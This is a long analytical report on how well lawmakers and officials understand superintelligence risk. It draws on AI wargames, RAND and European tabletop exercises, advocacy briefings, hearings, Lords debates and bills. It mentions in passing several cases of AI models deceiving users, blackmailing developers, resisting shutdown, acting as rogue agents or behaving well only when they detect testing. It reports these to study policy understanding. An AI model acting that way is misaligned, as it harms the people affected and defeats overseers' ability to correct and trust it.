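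Players usually form four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything from a treaty to a naval blockade, and decides how to divide its AI research between more powerful systems and safety. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then determines the results for all teams at once, using dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

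In the game, research leads step by step towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues link this term to others such as AGI, so the game is more about the approach to superintelligence than superintelligence itself. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

The games tended to go badly in similar ways. When research was public, the companies almost always raced, much as the Armstrong race model predicts for closely matched rivals. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns.

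Some players agreed to pause before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better. But players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually cheated. In quite a few games, the losing side launched an attack to stop the leading side. Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation while companies were automating jobs on a large scale.

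Ignorance can't be the main explanation for this. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players either worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. They knew the arguments about safety, often made them aloud, and deployed anyway. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that giving governments and companies more information won't be enough, and that their incentives have to change.

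However, the game's designers chose its incentives. Teams have victory conditions, a team that holds back on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit, and nobody dies if a team decides wrongly. The designers also set the game up so that companies would get ahead of governments unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. They made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to challenge players' assumptions, although they later found that real progress had come surprisingly close to the game's pace.

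Players' assumptions about real governments also affected the results. Most players were young, educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America. They tended to play China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and an American election that replaced a Democrat with a Republican usually destroyed trust between countries. This shows what the players thought of Chinese officials and Republican presidents, but it is very weak evidence of what either would do.

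The listed clients included AI companies, insurers, universities, student groups and think tanks, but no governments. Another five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote up its lessons, but they had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They may have forgotten some exceptions, though they would probably remember a team that refused to deploy.

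The facilitators thought that many players came to accept that AI could change the world radically, and that players became humbler about their own plans after watching other teams ruin them. Early in a game, players tended to worry about privacy and biased algorithms, and by the end they worried more about catastrophe. But the AI in the game grows more dangerous every turn, so their worries would have shifted even if they had learnt nothing about the real technology. These were the facilitators' impressions, and in 2024 a proper study using surveys and interviews was still to come.

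### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND has brought people with government experience into its games. By autumn 2025, it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, according to RAND's Rich Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds.

A game takes two hours and requires no preparation. In the American version, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like the present. The players hear a briefing, question an expert, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps.

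*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario that deals most directly with racing. In it, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

The players disagreed about what to do, in line with their different beliefs. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those who stressed safety would give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead favoured more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures, much as the race models would predict.

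Nobody in the room could settle the factual question behind the argument. Players wanted the government to be able to check whether a company really had built AGI and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Asking for that is a sign of good judgement. But Predd and colleagues don't report how many players took each side, so their summary can't be used to tell which view officials tend to hold.

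*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a second scenario, about loss of control. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

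In the first turn, players kept returning to the question of who was behind the attack, because the two possible culprits called for incompatible responses. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could start a confrontation with the country whose help it most needed.

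In the second turn, players wanted to strike back at the AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted secure communications, ways to shut down particular systems, and a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. Many thought the United States had neither the plans nor the tools to respond, which is more useful to know than whether they felt well informed.

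This scenario can't show whether officials take loss of control seriously in ordinary times, because the second-turn briefing tells them it has happened. They don't have to weigh weak evidence, overrule a sceptical colleague or spend money on a danger that may never arrive. The first turn is a better test, because players have to think of a rogue AI as one of several possible culprits, but Smith and colleagues don't say how many players considered it likely.

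It also matters who was playing. Smith and colleagues' figures for the four runs add up as follows:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government figures ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
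| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts, and only one player in the third run had worked in government. Only the fourth run looked much like a meeting of officials. There is also a selection effect, because RAND looked for people whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, or who had already shown an interest in AI. Because people in a meeting influence one another, the four runs are closer to four independent observations than to 50.

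### Exercises in 2026

The European exercises resembled real cabinets more closely. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

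In the scenario, criminals use a fictional model called FlowGPT to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the developer, so acting against it means admitting a mistake and damaging a national champion. In the second turn, a rival model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone can download it, so pressuring one company no longer solves the problem.

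The officials lost time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a crisis. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account, which illustrates the limits of safety testing. An official may understand that a developer's assessment could be biased and still have nothing else to go on. A technical team with its own access to the model might fix that, but better briefings would not.

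FlowGPT is a tool that criminals misuse, a more familiar threat than an AI with its own aims. The threat in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is also more familiar, a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Across ten runs with 119 participants, players debated whether AI had fundamentally changed the threat of biological weapons or merely made existing threats worse, and whether to restrict the models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance, which would also help against natural outbreaks. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 other games, which were about economic disruption. Officials who have played only these games may be well prepared for misuse and unemployment but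 never have had to consider why AI might be hard to control.

### The influence of the scenario's author

Girven says RAND's games are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict events. That is sensible, but readers can easily forget it. RAND's note-takers listen for the capabilities and plans that players want, so every game produces a list of things for the government to build. A player who thought the scenario absurd would have little effect on the list. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control because it could do great harm, though they thought it unclear how it might happen. Their funding included gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who also support work on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

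In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026) objects to how people use such scenarios. He criticizes exercises inside AI companies, which Axios reported in October 2026 along with the companies' efforts to educate Congress. Lawson argues that cybersecurity debates have followed the same pattern for thirty years, in which experts imagine a catastrophe and journalists then treat the fact that serious people are imagining it as evidence that it is coming.

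He is right that a scenario is not evidence of its own likelihood. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister. The paper urges governments to act immediately, partly on the grounds that the most challenging scenarios are becoming more plausible. They may well be, but a day of discussion can't establish that. Evidence has to come from outside the exercise, and there is now some, because the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face makes RAND's scenario of rogue agents from the previous year look less far-fetched.

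Researchers could learn more about officials' understanding from these games by using the method of the email experiments. They could run the same scenario with many groups of officials and give a randomly chosen half a short briefing on why AI is hard to control. If both halves made the same recommendations, a lack of understanding would probably not be driving their choices. RAND already plans to vary the tools and plans available to players, so varying what they know would be a small addition. It would take dozens of groups, though, and senior officials are hard to recruit.

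None of the published accounts mentions a sitting head of government among the players. In RAND's American games, the group sends its recommendation to a president who isn't there. The games therefore leave out the reasons a real president might overrule unanimous advisers, such as an election, a promise to a donor or a conversation with China's leader the night before. Few presidents or prime ministers would want note-takers in the room while they found out what they didn't know, even though a game takes only two hours and requires no preparation.

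## What lawmakers say in briefings and in public

Legislators discuss superintelligence in private meetings with advocates and publicly in hearings, debates and bills. In private they can admit what they don't know, but nearly all accounts of these meetings come from the advocates. Public statements are easier to check, but a legislator may be reading words someone else wrote.

### What advocates found in private meetings

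The fullest account comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes 140 introductory briefings she gave in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42% of the briefings were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

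García Martínez asked the parliamentarians to sign a short statement. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but not for a ban.

Her most useful finding is that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to. They had apparently thought AI worked like ordinary software.

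An earlier report on the first 70 or so briefings, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025), estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot now and then for simple tasks. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". One parliamentarian assumed that if a company was building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Others thought an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against people.

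Few lawmakers had time to learn more. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff at all. Knowledge was also of little use to lawmakers who didn't know how to act on it. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to say that they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

The first staff and MPs to see ControlAI's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. García Martínez says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. The number then grew steadily to between 40 and 50, and faster after that, as supporters introduced her to colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

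American congressional staff had been just as open and just as busy. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, discusses about 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. Many staffers found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, and some were already worried, though Orpheus had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction. They also asked very basic questions, such as what a large language model is. Many were glad that somebody was working on the problem but had no plans to work on it themselves. In about a tenth of offices, the member of Congress was considering legislation.

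In the meetings with staff, Orpheus rarely stressed loss of control, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement, and later regretted not stressing them more. The meetings therefore show that staff were open to the idea that AI is dangerous, but they provide very little evidence about whether staff understood why it might be hard to control.

The Center for AI Policy, which wrote model legislation and lobbied Congress until it ran out of money, raised superintelligence directly. When its staff talked about banning or pausing research on it, congressional aides tended to stare blankly and end the meeting quickly. The aides showed respectful interest in proposals for compulsory safety audits and invited the staff back.

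This seems to contradict ControlAI's experience, but the two groups asked for different things. ControlAI first asked for regulation, which is closer to the audits that American staff were willing to discuss, and turned to a ban once parliamentarians knew the subject better. Britain also has less to lose from a ban than the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. An aide who ends a meeting about a ban may be confused, or may know that the proposal has no chance in Congress.

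### What a signature is worth

These accounts all come from campaigners, who have an interest in showing that lawmakers know little before a briefing and that the briefing persuades them. García Martínez and Orpheus both admit that reactions are hard to read because parliamentarians and their staff are polite to visitors. So García Martínez gives more weight to actions, such as signing the statement or introducing her to a colleague. She considers a public stance a verifiable signal that a parliamentarian understands the issue and cares about it.

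A parliamentarian's signature is better evidence that they care about the issue than that they understand it. The sentence about extinction only reports what experts have said, so a parliamentarian who thinks the experts are wrong could still accept it as true. The staff who predicted that nobody would sign overestimated how much the word "extinction" would frighten people, but the signatories didn't have to say that they expected extinction or explain how it might happen.

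Later signatures are probably weaker evidence of understanding than early ones. In May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met were signing, and a year later about one in two were. The briefings may have improved, and AI had advanced, but she also says parliamentarians found it easier to sign once trusted colleagues had. Early signers took more of a risk, so they had more reason to think about it first.

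People who make time for a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably more curious about it than their colleagues, so the share who signed is a poor guide to Parliament as a whole. But the same bias makes the finding about deceptive behaviour more convincing. If the curious ones were surprised that nobody programs this behaviour, the rest probably don't know either.

An evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza, gives more figures, but it is not independent. Its authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

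They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so only about 7% of MPs had signed. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. These meetings account for roughly 80 signatures at most, so dozens of people seem to have signed without a briefing or before theirs began.

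The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians unusually fast for a campaign of about three people. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won 246 supporters in five and a half years, or about 45 a year, compared with about 94 a year for ControlAI. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI did in 16 months. The evaluators also used their own judgment to rate how demanding each campaign's request was, and they rated ControlAI's as high. The comparison doesn't measure whether the parliamentarians understood what they were signing.

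ControlAI mostly reached backbenchers. The evaluation counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between a minister and ControlAI. The comparison is uneven because the group concentrated on Parliament and ministers meet companies as part of their job. Even so, most of the people ControlAI surprised were not running the government's AI policy.

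### Scoring every member of Congress

Advocates meet only some legislators. One analyst spent a few hundred dollars trying to cover all of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and how much they focused on competition with China. The analyst compared these scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

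Roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously, including members of both parties. Those most worried about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats. Members of both parties often brought up China, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk about little else. Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members.

Three of the members of Congress most concerned about safety had technical training. Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning at 75. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit the weak link between knowledge and worry that Field found among AI researchers.

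Claude could miss or misquote a statement, and GPT-4o could misread it. The analyst checked the published quotations and some of the scores, found at least one small mistake, and described the scores as noisy. The error rate would be much clearer if a human coder had scored a random sample of members without seeing GPT-4o's answers.

More seriously, some of the quotations don't support the label. Representative Eric Burlison qualified by calling AI probably "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", but someone who thinks AI resembles electricity could say the same. Senator Mike Rounds had warned that criminals could use AI to create pandemics, a danger that doesn't require AGI. The true number could therefore be well below 20, but it could also be well above 20, because members who say nothing in public may still have thought about the subject.

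Awareness of AI's dangers does not always lead to caution. Representative Bruce Westerman said that humankind might have been better off without AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and it was now a race. His case for racing depends on what rivals will do, so another briefing on the dangers would probably not change it.

### Questions in Congress

In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that members showed a grasp of the subject that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Jill Tokuda asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of an advanced system and face an independent superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of AI doing AI research. Neal Dunn brought up an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had blackmailed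 its developers. Ro Khanna wanted outsiders to verify that companies met safety standards.

Several of these questions show more than awareness of the issue. Tokuda treated loss of control as a danger whichever country builds the AI, the point a half-informed leader is most likely to miss. Moran had picked out recursive self-improvement, the development that now worries Anthropic most. But staff often write members' questions, and Tokuda began by citing testimony from a witness, Mark Beall, who had called superintelligence one of the greatest existential threats. A follow-up to an unexpected answer would be better evidence of understanding, because a member has to think of it on the spot.

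Raja Krishnamoorthi told the hearing that he was working on a bill to require AGI "to be aligned with human values". Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, so this would achieve little as an instruction to engineers. It makes more sense as a condition for release, and Krishnamoorthi also said that no AI should come out "until we know it's safe". The difficulty is then deciding what would count as knowing that an AI is safe. Transformer noted that Congress was also considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws at the time.

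A House Oversight subcommittee held a less formal discussion on 16 April 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously because people need to know much more about how the models work. Beall, also on this panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on national security concerns.

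Crane asked the right people an important question, which is reasonable for a legislator without technical training. His question shows that he was aware of the danger, but not what he made of the answers.

Most of the discussion was about other things, including pornographic deepfakes, government workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use. Burlison, one of the 20 or so members who supposedly take AGI seriously, compared an automated factory to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. John McGuire worried that an AI might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral. McGuire may not have thought of it this way, but this is a question about alignment, because an AI that refuses orders is a problem for its commander even if its morals are good.

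Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said, "I don't have faith in this institution" to put sensible safeguards in place. If he is right, Congress could fail to act even if many members understood the danger.

### Debates in the House of Lords

The Lords debated the control of advanced AI on 8 January 2026 and an international moratorium on superintelligence three weeks later. MPs had debated AI safety in December (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Fairfax, who opened the first Lords debate, thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked the group in the second debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

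Peers' speeches show ControlAI's influence. In her 2025 advice to other campaigners, García Martínez recommended giving parliamentarians short, memorable arguments to repeat, such as the phrase "AI is grown, not built" and Dario Amodei's remark that people understand maybe 3% of how AI systems work. On 8 January, Foster told the Lords that modern AI systems are "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown", and Lord Goldsmith quoted the 3%. On 29 January, Lord Clement-Jones used both. Foster also said that day that superintelligence could compromise national security and upend international stability. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an amendment, written with ControlAI's help, that used almost the same words seven weeks later.

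Repeating a phrase that someone has supplied and recommended, such as "grown, not built", is weak evidence of understanding, although the phrase is a fair summary of how developers train a model and people who understand a subject often learnt it from someone else's wording. What speakers say in their own words is better evidence. Lord Strasburger described recursive self-improvement and an AI's tendency to seek power quite accurately, but then defined misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed" so that they no longer match humanity's interests. The more common worry is that training gives a system the wrong goals from the start, in which case guarding against tampering would not be enough.

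Many speakers relied on authority. Baroness Cass said that if AI executives were worried, she was worried. A paediatrician or a former minister is sensible to listen to experts, but the experts disagree, and a peer who knows only that some of them are frightened can't tell how far to trust the others. Peers did have a neutral briefing from the House of Lords Library, prepared for the first debate, with a section on loss of control.

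Some of the strongest evidence of understanding came from peers who opposed a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko distinguished AI that is superhuman at one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, from general AI. He described the range of expert opinion, from Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, to Yann LeCun, who doesn't expect language models to reach it. He concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium, and asked the government to consult on legally requiring companies to open their models to safety testing. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, so she proposed steps that Britain could take alone.

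Other objections were weaker. Lord Markham feared that if the West stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build superintelligence first, because it takes fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and is easier to hide. Training runs are hard to detect, but the most capable models require enormous data centres full of scarce chips, so a terrorist group is very unlikely to compete. He also argued against a "one-sided moratorium", although Hunt had asked for an international one. Baroness Bennett doubted that language models would reach human-level intelligence without a physical body, and thought that power cuts and damaged undersea cables deserved more attention. Her position is coherent, and the cables may deserve more attention even if she is wrong about language models.

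Ministers' answers are even weaker evidence of what they understand, because officials usually write them. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd wrote that there was considerable debate about AGI and superintelligence "but the possibility of their development must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three weeks later another minister, Kanishka Narayan, used the same sentence word for word in a separate answer on Parallel Parliament. By 26 January 2026 the government was telling the Lords that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

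A cautious statement changed quickly during question time on 3 February. Lord Leong said for the government that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Berger immediately thanked him for indicating that superintelligent AI was expected within "the next couple of years". A few minutes later, Lord Ranger said that most experts expected AGI, which he also called the singularity, between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and nobody asked whether the three speakers were talking about the same thing.

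Viscount Colville then asked whether Britain might require developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model, as he said California did. Leong replied by talking about investment in British AI, skills training for 10 million people and help for small businesses. He may not have understood the question, or he may have had no approved answer and read out the closest prepared one.

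### What a blunder proves

People who think politicians are hopeless with technology usually cite a few famous moments, several of which Rusbridger collects in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI* (October 2026). In 2018 Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if users didn't pay, and Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The same year, Representative Steve King questioned the head of Google about an iPhone, which Apple makes. Another senator asked about "emailing within WhatsApp". In 2006 Senator Ted Stevens, who had a leading role in internet policy, called the internet "a series of tubes" while explaining why a message had reached him days late.

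A blunder like these is good evidence that a lawmaker didn't know a particular fact at the time, but weak evidence about the whole legislature, because people remember and share the worst moments and forget the hours of competent questioning around them. It also doesn't show that the lawmaker's judgement was poor. A senator who thinks people send email on WhatsApp may still be right to worry about what Facebook does with private messages, and understanding the app wouldn't necessarily make the senator more skeptical of the company's claims.

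Rusbridger argues that lawmakers who still struggle with social media have no hope of overseeing AI. He asked ChatGPT how many of the 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies, and it named one, Allison Gardner, who has a doctorate in computational biology. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence, though the true number may well be small.

The hearings and debates of 2025 and 2026 don't fit the stereotype of uninformed lawmakers. Members of Congress asked about loss of control and automated research, and several peers explained roughly how developers train AI. But lawmakers can avoid blunders without understanding the subject. Hatch and Stevens showed what they didn't understand because they spoke in their own words. A legislator who accurately reads out a campaign group's lines will look much better informed, but may not be. Strasburger's mistake about misalignment was subtler than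 the one about WhatsApp, and nobody in the chamber corrected it.

### Whether bills show comprehension

Writing a bill means turning a general worry into exact rules, so the text can show whether its drafters understand the problem, though they are often not the legislators who sponsor it.

| Bill | One provision | Who is behind it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Makes it a crime to work on AI that does AI research without human approval at each stage | ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel MP introduced it | Not law, and the government has refused to support it |
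| FRONTIER Act (US) | Lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan | Revised, not law |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Requires government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Sen. Adam Schiff | New, not law |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft |

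The British bill shows a detailed grasp of recursive self-improvement. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a text published before the bill reached Parliament, would make it an offence to pursue AI that carries out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". An AI has this autonomy if it decides or materially influences the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. An individual could go to prison for life. The offence covers research without human oversight but not the ordinary use of AI to write code under direction.

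The definition of material autonomy has a gap, though. In the bill's section on dangerous skills, such as hacking, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" doesn't count, but the definition has no such condition. A company could have an employee approve each stage without reading it and argue that its AI was not acting autonomously. Companies would be tempted to do this because careful review slows research down. Some of the cross-references in this version are also wrong, which suggests haste more than misunderstanding. The version that Sobel introduced may differ.

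ControlAI says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, so Sobel's own understanding is easier to judge from what he says. When he introduced the bill on 8 September 2026, he described superintelligence as "an entity in its own right" that could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. His description covers the main points of the case for prohibition, though ControlAI describes the danger in the same way.

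Such bills very rarely become law without government support, which this one lacks. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks. Sobel had argued that the bill would force the government to reckon with the threat, and he wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency next year. If the bill's main purpose is to put pressure on the government, a loophole matters less than it would in a bill about to become law.

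*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main US proposals on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists as H.R. 9925, is the least prescriptive. Its lack of binding safety standards could reflect an understanding that nobody yet knows which standards would be enough, or it could be a compromise to win votes. Trahan has also changed her position on state AI laws. In June, she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would have overridden those laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Her revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place. She may have responded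 to the summer's incidents or to a change in what her colleagues would accept.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much as governments license medicines. This would keep a model that failed its tests away from the public. But a company can use a model internally for months before selling it, and during that time the model could help build its successor. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent this. Someone thinking mainly about criminals misusing AI could easily overlook this problem, while someone thinking about recursive self-improvement would probably notice it.

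The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with superintelligence. Besides allowing limits on the growth of capabilities, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Amodei also called for evaluators and speed limits in November. One of the bill's sponsors, Congressman Beyer, went back to university to study machine learning, so at least one sponsor could probably explain the bill. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then AI would be handling tasks about 23 times as long if Anthropic's estimate of the pace holds. Setting up a competent regulator takes time, but a sponsor who accepts that estimate should be able to say what would protect the public in the meantime.

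Hashim and colleagues identify the bills' sponsors, but a sponsor may not have written a particular clause. A reporter could learn more by asking Schiff whether his approval rule covers models that companies use only internally, or by asking Trahan how a regulator should treat a model that behaves well because it has detected that it is being tested.

None of the American proposals is close to becoming law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, but the sponsors have not yet turned their draft into a formal bill. Eleven earlier AI bills got through committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in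 early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

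## How heads of government have spoken and acted

Presidents and prime ministers have been making decisions about AI while Congress's AI bills are pending. Their understanding matters more than any single legislator's, but it is harder to observe because few people get to ask them follow-up questions.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Joe Biden asked many questions about AI, according to his aides. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that he had pressed executives and campaigners about what the technology could do. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and mentioned fake pictures of the president's dog and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Both examples involve people misusing AI, and don't show whether Biden also asked why AI might be hard to control, though he may have. That month Biden signed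 the order that made developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, talked directly about superintelligence in a speech a week before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that people didn't need to lose sleep over it. He set up a safety institute but declined to rush into regulation, asking how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. If Sunak really thought the risk was small and poorly understood, paying for research and testing was a reasonable response. It also served his aim of having Britain lead the world's discussions of AI safety.

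The tone changed at the Paris summit of February 2025, where the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Three months later Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race with China can end in loss of control. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He showed more knowledge of the argument about AI risk in the interview than in his Paris speech.

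In February 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke about "the rejection of global governance" at a summit in New Delhi, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But the administration was also becoming more interested in security. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reported that the three companies had agreed to let the Commerce Department assess early versions of their models before release. In a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and acknowledged that advanced AI also brings "new national security considerations".

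### September 2026

Amodei's call for a slowdown dominated the news over the second weekend of September. Trump responded on Monday 14 September in several posts on Truth Social. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes them at length. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also wrote "Whoever wins AI — wins!" and, in another post, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" He described a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers" that made only China happy. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and said the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies.

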